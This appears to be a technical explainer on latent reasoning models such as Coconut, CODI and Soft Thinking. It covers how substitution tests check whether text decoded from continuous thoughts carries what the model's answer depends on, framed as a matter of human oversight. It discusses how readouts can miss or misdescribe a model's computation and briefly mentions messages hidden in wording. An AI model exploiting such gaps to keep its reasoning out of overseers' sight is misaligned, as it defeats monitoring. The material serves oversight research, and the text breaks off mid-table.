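# Replacing a model's latent thoughts with their decoded text to test whether the text is sufficient

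## Continuous thoughts and the ways of reading them

A latent reasoning model is a language model that keeps some or all of the intermediate steps of a problem as vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of writing them in words. Each vector that it feeds back to itself in place of a word is a continuous thought, also called a "latent thought". People cannot read these vectors directly, so researchers have developed readouts, which are procedures that turn a continuous thought into tokens or sentences. A substitution test checks a readout by replacing the vectors with the decoded text and having the model answer from that. If the answers stay the same, the text carried what the model needed from the vectors, whereas worse answers mean that the text left out something that mattered.

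Researchers are interested in such tests partly because of oversight. When a model reasons in words, people can inspect the record it leaves, even if that record is imperfect. A latent reasoning model leaves only vectors, and a readout of them can substitute for such a record only if it captures what the answer depends on.

### From written steps to vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every token in its vocabulary has an embedding, a vector that stands for it at the model's input. To produce the next token, the model passes the embeddings of all the tokens so far through its layers, and at the last position this yields a hidden state, $h_t$, of the same width as an embedding: 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 2,048 in Llama-3.2-1B, two small models common in this research. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to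 Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, write the step that follows as

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t).$$

Here $W$ is the output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying by $W$ gives each token a score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model then picks a token, looks up its embedding, appends that to the input and repeats the process. Chain-of-thought reasoning is this loop run for dozens or thousands of tokens before the answer.

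Choosing a token is the bottleneck in the loop, because only that token passes from the top of the network back to the bottom. Later positions can still attend to what the model's layers computed at earlier positions. Kshirsagar (2026) therefore slightly overstates the loss in *The Weight of Silence*, writing that whatever the hidden state represented beyond the chosen word, such as a spread over several plausible next steps, disappears at decoding.

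*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) estimates how much capacity is lost when a hidden state is reduced to a token. A token carries about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 16-bit numbers can hold 40,960, about 2,700 times as many. These figures are capacities, and the hidden state may hold very little information relevant to the problem.

In latent reasoning, the model still computes a hidden state at each step, but it feeds a vector straight back in as the next input instead of choosing a token and looking up its embedding. Designs differ in which vector is fed back and in how the model learns to use it.

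### Coconut, CODI and Soft Thinking

Hao and colleagues call their design Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". After the question comes a marker that opens the latent phase. From there on, the model takes the last hidden state at each position and uses it, unchanged, as the input embedding of the next position. A closing marker ends the phase, and the model goes back to writing ordinary tokens. The experimenter fixes the number of thoughts in advance. (Hao and colleagues also tried a small classifier that decides when to stop, and found that it worked about as well.)

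A pretrained model has never received its own hidden states as input, so Coconut trains it in stages. The model first learns from ordinary written solutions. At stage $k$, $k \times c$ continuous thoughts replace the first $k$ written steps, where $c$ is the number of thoughts per deleted step. Hao and colleagues set $c=2$ for arithmetic. For example, one problem describes 600 employees, of whom 30% got a promotion and 10% a bonus, and its solution is 600×30/100=180, 600×10/100=60, 180+60=240, 600−240=360. At stage 1, two thoughts replace the first equation and the model writes the other three. At stage 3, six thoughts replace the first three equations. A final stage keeps the six thoughts and deletes the remaining written steps, so the model goes directly from thoughts to answer.

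Coconut's training loss counts only the text that comes after the thoughts. It rewards a thought for helping to predict the rest of the solution, and Hao and colleagues stress that it does not push the thought to compress the words it replaced. Someone who tries to read a Coconut thought may therefore find that it resembles a translation of the deleted equation, but the training does not require this.

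*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the staged curriculum with a single round of training in which one model acts as both teacher and student. As teacher, it learns to write out the solution and the answer. As student, it receives only the question, produces six continuous thoughts and then gives the answer. A small trained network (two layers followed by a normalisation) transforms each hidden state before it goes back into the model. The loss is a weighted sum of three terms. The first two are the usual penalties for predicting the wrong token, one for the teacher's solution and answer and one for the student's answer. The third compares the hidden states of teacher and student at the colon in "The answer is:" and penalises the sum of the absolute differences across every layer. This trains the student to reach the colon in the state that a full written solution would have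 produced. Gradients from this term reach only the student. Shen and colleagues also cut the last equation from the teacher's solution, because otherwise the teacher could copy the answer from it, and its state at the colon would reflect little of the reasoning.

So CODI supervises the end point of the latent phase but not the thoughts themselves. Its loss doesn't require the second thought, or any other, to encode the first calculation.

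Soft Thinking, by Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, involves no training at all. At each reasoning step the model computes its next-token probabilities as usual. It then skips the choice and feeds back the average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities:

$$\tilde{e}_{\text{next}} = \sum_{k=1}^{|V|} p[k]\, e(k),$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, $p[k]$ the probability of token $k$ and $e(k)$ its embedding. The result is a soft token. If the model gives "add" a probability of 0.7 and "subtract" 0.3, the next input is seven tenths of the one embedding plus three tenths of the other. If it gives one token a probability of 1, the formula returns that token's embedding and the step is an ordinary written step. In practice Zhang and colleagues first drop the improbable tokens and rescale the rest. Thinking stops when the likeliest token is the end-of-thinking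 marker, or when the probabilities have stayed concentrated for a set number of steps in a row (a rule they call Cold Stop, meant to keep the model from sliding into repetition on inputs unlike anything in its training). The final answer comes out in ordinary tokens.

Zhang and colleagues go through the probabilities because a raw hidden state typically fits badly at the input of a larger model, even after extensive retraining. Models above about 7 billion parameters typically keep separate matrices for input embeddings and output scores. Small models typically use the same matrix for both, so a hidden state fed back as an input is at least in a related space. A soft token avoids the mismatch because it consists of embeddings. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) explain that a soft token always lies somewhere between the embeddings of real words,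 while a Coconut thought can be any point in the space. Soft tokens are therefore much easier to replace with words than Coconut thoughts are.

### Readouts

The simplest readout, vocabulary projection, multiplies the vector by the model's own output matrix, as though the model were about to write a word, and takes the tokens with the highest scores. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, applies the term to any internal vector and gives the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, as its best-known form. In written reasoning, the top token at the last layer is the word the model writes. *Lapras* (2026), a study of latent reasoning about time series, points out that with continuous thoughts the top token is only a diagnostic, because the model never commits to it and several candidates can keep their probability from one step to the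 next.

The experimenter chooses how many tokens to read off at each position, and this choice changes what the readout shows. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) gives an example in which a Coconut model is asked how long Carmen played if she takes 10 minutes over a crossword and 5 over a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The top-1 readout, the single best token at each position, gives the three intermediate results of the correct solution, 30, 40 and 70, in that order, with separators and other uninformative tokens in between. The top-3 readout also shows the factors of each multiplication. The tokens "3" and "10" rank second and third one position before the 30, and "5" and "8" rank second and third one position before the 40.

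A CODI example from Shen and colleagues looks sparser. In the problem, Walt walks 4 miles on Monday, 6 times as many on Tuesday and 41 in total by Wednesday. The top-1 tokens are 24, then 28 three times, with punctuation in between, and the model answers 13. Neither 4 nor 6 appears even among the top five tokens.

Multiplying a vector by the output matrix loses little information. The matrix has tens of thousands of rows, so the complete list of scores would generally be enough to work out all 768 numbers of a GPT-2 vector. The loss comes from cutting the list to one token, or to ten. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the top ten tokens covered at least 90% of the probability on the median problem for three of their four arithmetic models. For the fourth, CODI on Llama-3.2-1B, it took the top 5,000 tokens to cover as much, so a list of ten from that model is a small sample.

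Coverage of probability also tends to overstate how much of the vector the decoded words capture. The model's next step takes in the vector, and two vectors can share the same ten most likely words but differ in directions that hardly affect any word's score. Projection produces only single tokens, so a number or name that the vocabulary splits into pieces never appears whole. In CODI, the projection is also applied to the hidden state before the small network transforms it, while the model receives the transformed version.

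Soft tokens are the exception, because the list of tokens with their weights is the thought itself. Decoding loses information only if it drops the weights or shortens the list.

Other groups train a model to write whole sentences from its thoughts. *SIM-CoT* (2025) adds a decoder during training that must produce the text of the $k$-th reasoning step from the $k$-th thought, and removes it at inference. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, instead train the latent reasoning model itself to put its thoughts into words. In both cases the training also shapes the thoughts, whereas projecting the thoughts of a finished Coconut model only reads them. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026) splits the system into a planner, which works in vectors, and a decoder, which turns them into text. Because this text never goes back to the planner, decoding errors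 don't affect later latent steps, and accurate decoding is not evidence that those steps could have run on the text.

A sentence can convey more than a handful of tokens, including the operation, the units and what a number counts. But it cannot spell out a vector of 768 numbers, and what it keeps depends on the texts that the decoder learned to write. It can also include details that were not in the latent step. In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026), where the latent steps are discrete codes rather than continuous thoughts, the decoder sometimes wrote "Ethan" for "Eliza" or "miles" for "meters". The paper treats these slips as harmless because the arithmetic came out right, but they matter more to someone who wants to know what the latent step contained. A decoder is a language model and will write a fluent sentence whether or not its input determines every word, and if it can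 make up a name, it can presumably make up a plausible equation too. Natural language autoencoders guard against this to some extent by training a second network to rebuild the vector from the sentence.

### The usual test problems

Most experiments on Coconut and CODI use the same three datasets. GSM8k-Aug has about 385,000 grade-school arithmetic word problems for training, with solutions reduced to bare equations like those in the example of the 600 employees. In PrOntoQA, the model is given a list of "is-a" relations and must decide whether a statement about an invented creature is true, which takes six steps. In ProsQA, it must decide which of two invented categories something belongs to (Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, every brimpus is a lempus, so Tom is a lempus). Hao and colleagues built ProsQA with more dead ends, so that solving it should require search.

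The dataset also affects the readout. The intermediate results in GSM8k-Aug are numbers, and many of them are single tokens. A word like "brimpus" takes several tokens, so vocabulary projection can show at best the first one.

### Decodable and sufficient

The 30, 40 and 70 in Carmen's problem look like steps the model used to reach its answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found correct solution steps in a large share of the problems that their arithmetic models got right, but they call this evidence correlational because finding the steps does not prove that the model uses them. According to *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), the model may instead take a shortcut through the prompt or through results stored from earlier positions, or it may have settled on its answer before the latent phase began. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) describes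 the same problem in models that reason about images, where the latent steps can be full of relevant information and still not affect the answer, because the model can look back at the image.

Or the model may depend on its thoughts while the decoded text captures only part of them. The token "30" doesn't show that it stands for minutes spent on crosswords, or that 40 should be added to it. The vector may hold that information, or the model may get it from the question and need only the number from the vector. The decoded tokens are the same in either case, so reading them can't determine which is true.

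A direct way to test a readout is to replace the model's continuous thoughts with the decoded text. The readout is causally sufficient if the model keeps giving the same answers, and the drop in accuracy shows how far the readout falls short. For Carmen's problem, this means giving the model 30, 40 and 70 as words and checking whether it still answers 70. It also means checking whether the model answers 70 with nothing in place of the thoughts.

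## How a substitution test is built and scored

A substitution test must run the model on each problem at least three times: with its original latent thoughts, with their decoded text instead, and with the thoughts removed or replaced by unrelated material. The accuracy of the last run is the floor.

This description leaves several choices open, and two teams that choose differently can get different numbers from the same model and readout.

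### Choices that change the result

The experimenter can replace one thought or all of them. Replacing one shows where in the sequence a readout fails, but it is a lenient test of the text because the thought's content can still reach the answer in other ways. The other vectors are unchanged and may hold the same information, and later positions can attend to what the layers computed at the position where the replaced thought arose. Replacing every thought closes these routes for all but the first, which arises at the marker that opens the latent phase, and that marker is not replaced. Studies of whether answers depend on latent states at all have used both methods. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) replaces all the latent states of its GPT-2 models at once, while Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, overwrite one of the six thoughts of a Coconut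 or CODI model, by default with zeros.

After a single swap, the later thoughts can stay as they were or the model can compute them again. Li and colleagues recompute them. If $\tilde h_t$ is the replacement for thought $t$ and $x$ is the question, then, leaving out any random sampling, every later thought becomes

$$\tilde h_{t'} = f_{t'}(\tilde h_{<t'},\, x) \quad \text{for } t' > t,$$

where $f_{t'}$ is the model's ordinary step. Holding the later thoughts fixed makes a readout look better than it is. Those vectors came from the original thought, and they can pass on whatever the text left out. With recomputation they come from the text, so a loss at one step can grow at the next, though the model may also recover the missing information from the question.

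An experimenter who replaces all the thoughts can either decode them from the untouched run and insert the whole text at once, or decode each thought as it appears and feed the text back before the model computes the next. After the first step, the second method decodes thoughts that the original run never contained. It therefore tests whether the model could have worked through text all along, rather than whether the text captures what the model computed in the original run.

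The simplest way to give the model the decoded text is to put a token's embedding into the slot that the thought occupied. This keeps the number of positions the same but allows only one token per thought. Longer text has to go in as ordinary writing, either inside the latent phase or in place of it. These options aren't equivalent, because in training a Coconut model receives its own vectors after the opening marker and written steps only outside the latent phase. In CODI, the embedding can go in either before or after the small network that normally transforms each hidden state. Re-encoding turns the text back into the kind of vectors the model was trained on, but it needs another trained component, which might respond to messages hidden in the wording.

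The reader is the model that answers from the text. If it is the latent reasoning model itself, the test measures what that model can do with the text. A different model may understand the text better and will often be better at the problems too, so its accuracy better reflects what a capable reader can get out of the text. The floor must be measured on the same reader. A large current model solves most grade-school arithmetic unaided, so comparing its score with a GPT-2 model's floor would attribute the reader's ability to the text. Zhao and colleagues argue for a single model for a different reason, which is that a separate decoder leaves a structural gap between the model that reasons and the model that explains. Sharing parameters doesn't guarantee a complete explanation, but a substitution test can check whether the explanation is complete.

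The last choice is how much text to put back. The top ten tokens may work where the top one fails, so a useful test repeats the substitution with lists of increasing length and reports accuracy at each. Replacing a result can also take more tokens than detecting it. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) counts an intermediate result as read when its first token matches, because Llama splits numbers above 999 into several tokens. That rule is reasonable for detecting 1,200 in a vector, but putting only the first token back would give the model the wrong number.

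### The gap and the recovered share

Two measures summarise the outcome. Let $A_{\text{latent}}$ be the accuracy with the original thoughts, $A_{\text{text}}$ the accuracy with the readout in their place, and $A_{\text{floor}}$ the accuracy at the floor. The substitution gap is

$$G = A_{\text{latent}} - A_{\text{text}},$$

and the recovered share is

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{latent}} - A_{\text{floor}}}.$$

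The gap is the number of accuracy points lost when the decoded text replaces the latent thoughts. The share is the fraction of the thoughts' contribution to accuracy that the text preserves. It is 0 if the text does no better than the floor and 1 if it restores the original accuracy.

In an invented example, a model gets 560 of 1,000 problems right with its latent thoughts, 300 without them, and 480 with decoded text in their place. The gap between the thoughts and the text is 56% − 48% = 8 points. The thoughts add 26 points to the model's accuracy and the text restores 18 of them, so the recovered share is 18/26, or about 0.69. If the model had got 460 right without its thoughts, the gap would still be 8 points, but the recovered share would be only 2/10.

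A net loss of 80 answers can hide a larger number of changes. Suppose that the problems in the example divide as follows:

| | Right with text | Wrong with text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with thoughts | 450 | 110 | 560 |
| Wrong with thoughts | 30 | 410 | 440 |
| Total | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

The text lost 110 correct answers and gained 30, so at least 140 answers changed. Another readout might lose 80 and gain none, which would give the same gap and the same share but follow the model more closely. A report should therefore give agreement problem by problem as well as the totals. For their single-thought swaps, Li and colleagues report a flip rate, the fraction of problems on which the answer differs from the original. By that definition, it also counts changes from one wrong answer to another, which the table above cannot show. The 410 problems in the table's lower right-hand cell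 may include many such changes.

A shared wrong answer is stronger evidence than a shared correct one that the text preserves what the latent thoughts contributed, at least when the answer is a free number and not one of a few options. Two runs can reach the correct answer by different routes, but they are less likely to both give the same wrong answer, such as 47, by coincidence. The model may also make the same mistake without any thoughts, so the floor run has to be checked for it too. The paired counts are also needed to calculate the sampling error. If 110 of 1,000 problems are solved only with the latent thoughts and 30 only with the text, the standard error of the accuracy gap is about 1.2 percentage points.

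A formula of the same form as the recovered share appears in research on written reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, study models that can either answer directly or write out their reasoning first. They take the hidden state at the position of the answer and use a sparse autoencoder, a trained network that rewrites a vector as a combination of relatively few active features, to find the features that are active both with and without the written reasoning. Their sufficiency test keeps only those shared features and measures the probability of the answer:

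$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{zero}}}{p_{\text{base}} - p_{\text{zero}}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{base}}$ is the probability of the model's answer when the vector is unchanged, $p_{\text{patch}}$ is its probability when the vector contains only the shared features, and $p_{\text{zero}}$ is its probability when the vector is set to zero.

Wang and colleagues use the same arithmetic as the recovered share, but they put back part of a vector instead of replacing it with text. They also score probability, which is more sensitive than the accuracy used in the recovered share. If the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, that answer is still the model's first choice, so accuracy doesn't change, but recovery (with a floor of 0) drops to 0.67. A substitution test can report both accuracy and probability-based recovery.

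The shared features gave an average recovery of 1.05. Recovery exceeds 1 when the replacement performs better than the original, and Wang and colleagues suggest that dropping the other features removed some interference. Decoded text can also score above 1, for instance when it spells out a step that the vectors handled badly.

Their comparison with random features shows that a high score can mislead. An equal number of features drawn at random from those active in the direct answer recovered 0.45 on average, which suggests that the choice of features matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the random features recovered between 0.92 and 0.94, so the choice made little difference there. Overlap may be part of the reason. On one dataset, about 13 of the roughly 18 features active in that model were shared, so a random draw of 13 would include most of them. Overlap can't fully explain the result,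 because about half the active features were shared in the smaller Qwen3 model, yet random draws there recovered only 0.07 to 0.14. The shared features' recovery of 1.02 in Llama on that dataset means little without the control's 0.92 for comparison, and a readout's recovered share of 0.9 needs the same kind of control.

### Choosing the floor

Unlike the gap, the share depends on the floor. In the invented example, if the experimenter fills the thought slots with meaningless tokens instead of removing them, and the model gets 350 right, the share falls from 0.69 to 130/210, or 0.62. If the slots instead hold text from other problems, which misleads the model so that it gets only 240 right, the share rises to 240/320, or 0.75. Each floor is valid for a different comparison, so a share is hard to interpret without a description of its floor.

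Li and colleagues compared six ways of spoiling a thought: replacing it with zeros, the average thought, or the average thought for that step; adding noise to it; and replacing it with either average plus noise. In their two CODI examples, the same steps tended to matter whichever method they used, but the weaker and noisier replacements usually changed fewer answers. A weak replacement therefore raises the floor, so the denominator omits part of what the thoughts contributed.

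When the floor is close to the original accuracy, the share is unreliable. If a model gets 560 problems right with its thoughts, 550 without them and 555 with text, the share is 0.5, but five more or five fewer correct answers with text would move it to 1 or 0. Such near-ties occur in practice. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer directly, in written steps or with continuous thoughts, so that all three modes shared the same training. On the logic tasks PrOntoQA and ProsQA, the Coconut versions were exactly as accurate with thoughts as without, which leaves the share undefined. The CODI versions differed by at most 0.4 points, which would be two answers on a test of 500 problems, too few for the share to be useful. On these tasks, an empty readout would have a gap near zero, and so would any other readout that did no harm.

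These models also show why the floor should come from a model with the same training. In the same study, a GPT-2 model with Coconut training scored 98.0% on ProsQA, and a separate GPT-2 model trained only to answer directly scored 76.0%. With the second model as the floor, the thoughts would seem to add 22 points, and a readout that restored accuracy to 98% would have a share of 100%. Most of those 22 points appear to come from Coconut's training, which includes worked solutions that the direct-answer model never saw.

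The answer format also affects the score, because a model can guess correctly a quarter of the time when choosing among four options but almost never when it has to produce a number. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* trained separate models on multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same arithmetic problems, so their results can be compared to see how far they depend on the format.

### Four sources of error

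An unfamiliar input can make a complete readout look incomplete. The other three errors make a poor readout look good, so a small gap may also result from errors that cancel out.

#### Unfamiliar inputs

A latent reasoning model is trained to work from vectors, so replacing them with words may disrupt its reasoning even if the words contain all the information it needs. The opposite problem is also well known. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) notes that it is often difficult to get a language model to use continuous tokens that were not part of its training. Li and colleagues list a related limitation of their own swaps: strong replacements such as zeros may push the model outside its normal range of states. Accuracy then falls for reasons unrelated to the lost information, both when measuring the floor and when testing the text.

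One control puts the correct written solution into the same slots, in the same form as the readout. Suppose the model in the invented example then gets only 500 problems right. Most of the 80-answer loss would then occur even with a text known to be complete, so the readout's 480 would look much better. If the model instead gets 560 or more right, the format isn't the problem and the readout does lack something.

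Another control is to retrain the model with text in the slots and then repeat the test. This removes the unfamiliarity but tests a changed model. During retraining, the model can learn to compute for itself what its vectors used to supply, or to get more out of a sparse readout than the original model could. The experimenter can limit this by keeping the retraining short and giving a second copy the same amount of retraining on text from other problems. The difference between the two copies then reflects what the right text adds. This still doesn't directly measure the original model, and a report of the result should say so.

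#### Solving the problem again

The reader sees the question, so it can work out the answer without using the text. The floor, measured with an empty slot, is meant to detect this, but it may be a poor comparison because any text can prompt a model to start calculating. Text decoded from another problem of the same type is a better control. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (Seddik and Fard, 2026) recommends the equivalent for vectors. It compares a thought with one from a different question in the same task, which holds general information about the task but none about the problem, and with a random vector, which holds neither. If text from another problem works almost as well as the right text, the readout has contributed little.

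Text from another problem can also hurt performance, as in the floor of 240 above, which makes the right text look more useful than it is. A more revealing test changes one number in a problem to create a twin, then inserts the twin's thoughts or text into the original. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* does this with thoughts and checks, for each pair, whether the decoded thought shows the twin's values and whether the answer changes to the twin's. Coconut's decoded thoughts showed the twin's values in 45% of pairs, but its answer changed to the twin's in only 9%. When decoded text replaces the thoughts, a reader that relies on the text should give the twin's answer, while one that solves the problem again from the question should give the original answer.

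The experimenter can also deny the reader the question. Seddik and Fard have a measure of this kind, again for vectors:

$$r_Y = \frac{CE(Y \mid \varnothing) - CE(Y \mid T)}{CE(Y \mid \varnothing) - CE(Y \mid Y)}.$$

$CE$ is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the model predicts the output $Y$. The prompt contains the thought $T$ and asks for the answer, but apparently doesn't include the question. The result is 0 if the thought helps no more than an empty prompt and 1 if it helps as much as the output text.

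This is a hard test, and failing it doesn't prove a readout insufficient, because the original model also had the question and may have used its thoughts only to work out what the question didn't state. Consistent with this, all six methods in the audit stayed closer to the empty prompt than to the full output, but two of them, CODI and SIM-CoT, did well on a divergence-based score that leaves the question in place. The two scores also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Passing is stronger evidence than failing, provided the text doesn't simply contain the answer.

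#### The answer in the readout

For Carmen's problem, the readout is 30, 40 and 70, and 70 is the final answer. A reader that copies the last number will be right without using the 30 or the 40. The readout may be accurate, since the model's last thought seems to hold the answer, but a correct response from such a reader gives no evidence that the text captured the earlier reasoning.

Masking the answer wherever it appears in the readout keeps the reader from copying it. If the readout contains 30, 40 and the answer 70, the reader still has to add 30 and 40 once the 70 is masked. Walt's problem needs no mask, because the readout contains 24 and 28 and the answer is 13. Masking also makes the test stricter, because it withholds a result that the model may have computed in its latent phase, and it can remove a needed intermediate value that happens to equal the answer, so it helps to report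 accuracy both with and without the mask. A further run with only the final answer left in the readout shows how accurate the reader could be by copying alone. If the reader does as well with the 70 as with all three numbers, the result is not evidence about the other two.

Wang and colleagues ran a comparable check on the features in their multiple-choice tasks. They fed each option letter to the model by itself, recorded which features it activated, and excluded those features from the set they deleted. On average 99.7% of the effect remained, so the features that mattered were not merely labels for A, B, C or D. They did not run this check on the arithmetic dataset, which has no fixed options. For numerical answers, masking the text is simpler than finding the features that encode a number, but the mask must also cover other forms of the answer that a readout may give, such as "seventy"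 or "one hour and ten minutes".

#### Extra computing steps

Every input token gives the model's layers another position at which to compute. If a 40-token sentence replaces a single thought, the model gets 39 extra positions, and it may use them to work on the problem whatever the sentence contains. The control is filler of equal length, such as a row of dots. Wang and colleagues list this test among several existing measures for written reasoning, where ellipses or similar symbols replace the written steps to show whether the answer depends on the words. In a substitution test, the score with filler also serves as a floor for comparison with the text's score, because both inputs have the same number of positions.

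The usual floor is the model's accuracy with its latent thoughts removed. Removing six thoughts also removes six positions, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to lost computation rather than lost content. Replacing the thoughts with six filler tokens separates these two effects. No other length control is needed if each thought is decoded into one token, but a decoder that writes sentences needs filler that matches the length of each sentence.

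### Sufficiency, necessity and sameness

Removing the thoughts tests whether they are causally necessary, not whether the readout is sufficient. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction, deleting the shared features to test necessity and keeping only those features to test sufficiency. One result doesn't imply the other. A model may depend heavily on thoughts that the readout fails to capture, or it may not need its thoughts at all, in which case every harmless readout passes the substitution test. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore recommend checking that the thoughts are necessary on a given dataset before studying how the model uses them.

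An experimenter who removes only one thought can also easily miss necessity. If two thoughts both hold the 30 in Carmen's problem, the model can do without either one but perhaps not without both. Li and colleagues also use "sufficiency" to mean the number of latent steps a model needs before the correct answer can be decoded. They test this by stopping the latent phase early, which shows how soon the vectors are enough but involves no text.

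Even a sufficient readout may not describe the computation the model carried out. In the problem about 600 employees, the written solution finds 180 promotions and 60 bonuses, adds them and subtracts 240 from 600. A model could also add 30% and 10%, subtract the total from 100% and take 60% of 600. Both procedures give 360. Suppose a model's vectors follow the second procedure, but a decoder trained on written solutions produces the first. The reader will answer 360 from the decoded text and the gap will be zero, even though the text misdescribes what the model did. Testing more problems won't reveal the mismatch if the two procedures always give the same answer.

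*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) similarly separates decoded text from the mechanism that produces the answer, in models that pass their hidden states through the same block of layers several times. It calls the text an "instrumented readout", and considers it a faithful snapshot of what the model represents at that moment because training applies the usual prediction loss to each of those states. That loss does make the decoded text meaningful as a prediction, but the state can also hold information that later computation uses and the text leaves out.

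Changing an intermediate value gives some evidence of whether the text and the vectors produce the answer by the same procedure. If the experimenter edits the decoded 180 to 200, a reader that follows the written solution should answer 340. This only shows how the reader uses the text. To test the vectors, the experimenter has to make the corresponding change in them, for example by swapping in a thought from a twin problem that has 200 promotions, and check whether the model also answers 340. If the responses match across many such changes, a shared procedure is more plausible, though a different procedure could still produce the same answers.

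Rating how well a text fits an answer can't separate these cases. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the consistency between the decoded reasoning and the final answer from 0 to 1, and the average was about 0.5 when the answer was correct and 0.26 when it was wrong. They took this difference as a sign that the text reflects genuine reasoning. But they didn't put the text back into the model, so they didn't test whether the model could have reached the correct answers from it. The ratings show only that consistency is associated with correct answers.

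## Whether the latent thoughts affect the answer at all

A substitution test can show that the decoded text is missing something only if the answer depends on what the thoughts contain. To check this, several groups have altered the thoughts without decoding them, by ending the latent phase early, deleting the thoughts, replacing them with zeros, noise or an average vector, or swapping in thoughts from another problem. Each method gives a possible floor for how well the model does without the content of its thoughts, and in one model these floors range from 1% to 43%.

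### Logic problems

Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran an early-stopping test on Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, all of which normally produce six latent thoughts. They inserted the marker that closes the latent phase after zero to five thoughts, forced the model to answer, and compared that answer with the one it gave after all six. They measured the smallest number of thoughts at which the two answers agree (the first match) and the number from which the answer no longer changes (the stable match). Both measures use the model's own six-thought answer as the reference, so they also cover problems it gets wrong.

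On PrOntoQA and ProsQA, the models had nearly always settled on their answer before the first thought. On average, their answer first matched the final one within the first 2.5% of the latent phase and matched it stably within the first 4%. On the same tasks, models that reason in written steps needed 47% to 98% of their steps before the answer settled. Stopping early gives a model trained on six thoughts an unfamiliar input, which would be expected to disturb its answers, so the result is more convincing because the answers didn't change.

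Dilgren and Wiegreffe also kept all six positions but replaced the thought in each with the average for that position, calculated from validation problems. Accuracy on the two logic tasks changed by at most 0.2 points. They also checked for subtler effects, such as thoughts that make the model more confident without changing its choice. On average, the probability of the final answer was close to 1 no matter how many thoughts the model had produced.

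Rizvi-Martel and colleagues reached the same conclusion with Coconut models fine-tuned on ProsQA. They deleted the models' latent thoughts and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two categories offered in the question. GPT-2 scored 99.0% with and without the thoughts. Without them, SmolLM2, a family of small open models, lost 1.0 point at 135 million parameters, 0.7 at 360 million and nothing at 1.7 billion.

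Projecting the latent thoughts onto the vocabulary suggests why. In a GPT-2 Coconut model, the final answer dominates the readout from the first latent position onwards, whereas a model trained on written steps favours the next category on the path until the end, when it favours the final one. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues infer that the Coconut model finds the answer in a single pass over the question and then copies it from thought to thought. Hao and colleagues had interpreted similar readouts as a search over several paths, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that the leading candidate in those readouts is usually the model's final answer.

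Models trained from scratch behave differently. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style networks on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 symbols. Removing the latent thoughts reduced accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8% in a two-layer model and from 91.2% to 34.1% in a twelve-layer model. The exact size of the drop is uncertain. Across three training runs with different random seeds, the two-layer design averaged 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without them, with a standard deviation of 8.4 points for the latter.

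Some of this drop may come from the training scheme, which pairs $i$ thoughts with the $i$-th node on the path, so the number of thoughts indicates which node to output. With no thoughts, the model may output an early node, as it was trained to. The 13.8% score fits this explanation because it is well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between the two categories in a ProsQA question. Filling the thought positions with uninformative vectors would show how much of the drop remains when the count is correct.

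Training from scratch doesn't guarantee that a model will depend on its thoughts, either. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' two-layer model, which had vectors of 768 numbers, depended heavily on them. They then made the network deeper and narrower while keeping the total size at about 15 million parameters. A twelve-layer version with vectors of 320 numbers scored 72.4% with thoughts and 70.0% without.

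### Arithmetic

On GSM8k-Aug, all four of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models needed some of their latent thoughts. The table shows the early-stopping percentages as numbers of thoughts. It also shows the accuracy with average thoughts, calculated by subtracting the reported losses.

| Model | First match (of 6) | Stable match (of 6) | Accuracy, own thoughts | Accuracy, average thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
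| Coconut, GPT-2 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 33.1% | 7.1% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 42.2% | 10.7% |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 | 1.4 | 35.7% | 29.9% |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.9 | 2.3 | 56.0% | 31.0% |

Three of the models lose at least 25 points when their thoughts stop carrying information about the problem. The exception is Coconut on Llama, which loses 5.8 points and scores about the same as a separate Llama model trained to answer directly (30.1%). With average thoughts, the two GPT-2 models do worse than their direct-answer counterpart, which scores 16.8%. They may have learned to do part of the calculation in the latent phase, or the average thoughts may push them toward wrong answers.

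An average of many thoughts is also a vector that the model might never produce. Thoughts from a real problem avoid this, but their result for Coconut is less clear. In the twin experiment of *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, Coconut's answer followed the inserted thoughts in only 9% of pairs. So the average-thought result shows that the GPT-2 Coconut model needs something specific in those positions, but not that it takes its intermediate results from there.

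The need for thoughts also depends on how the model was trained. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's multi-mode models, which learned to answer directly as well as with thoughts, gained little from thinking even on arithmetic:

| Multi-mode model, GSM8k-Aug | With thoughts | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
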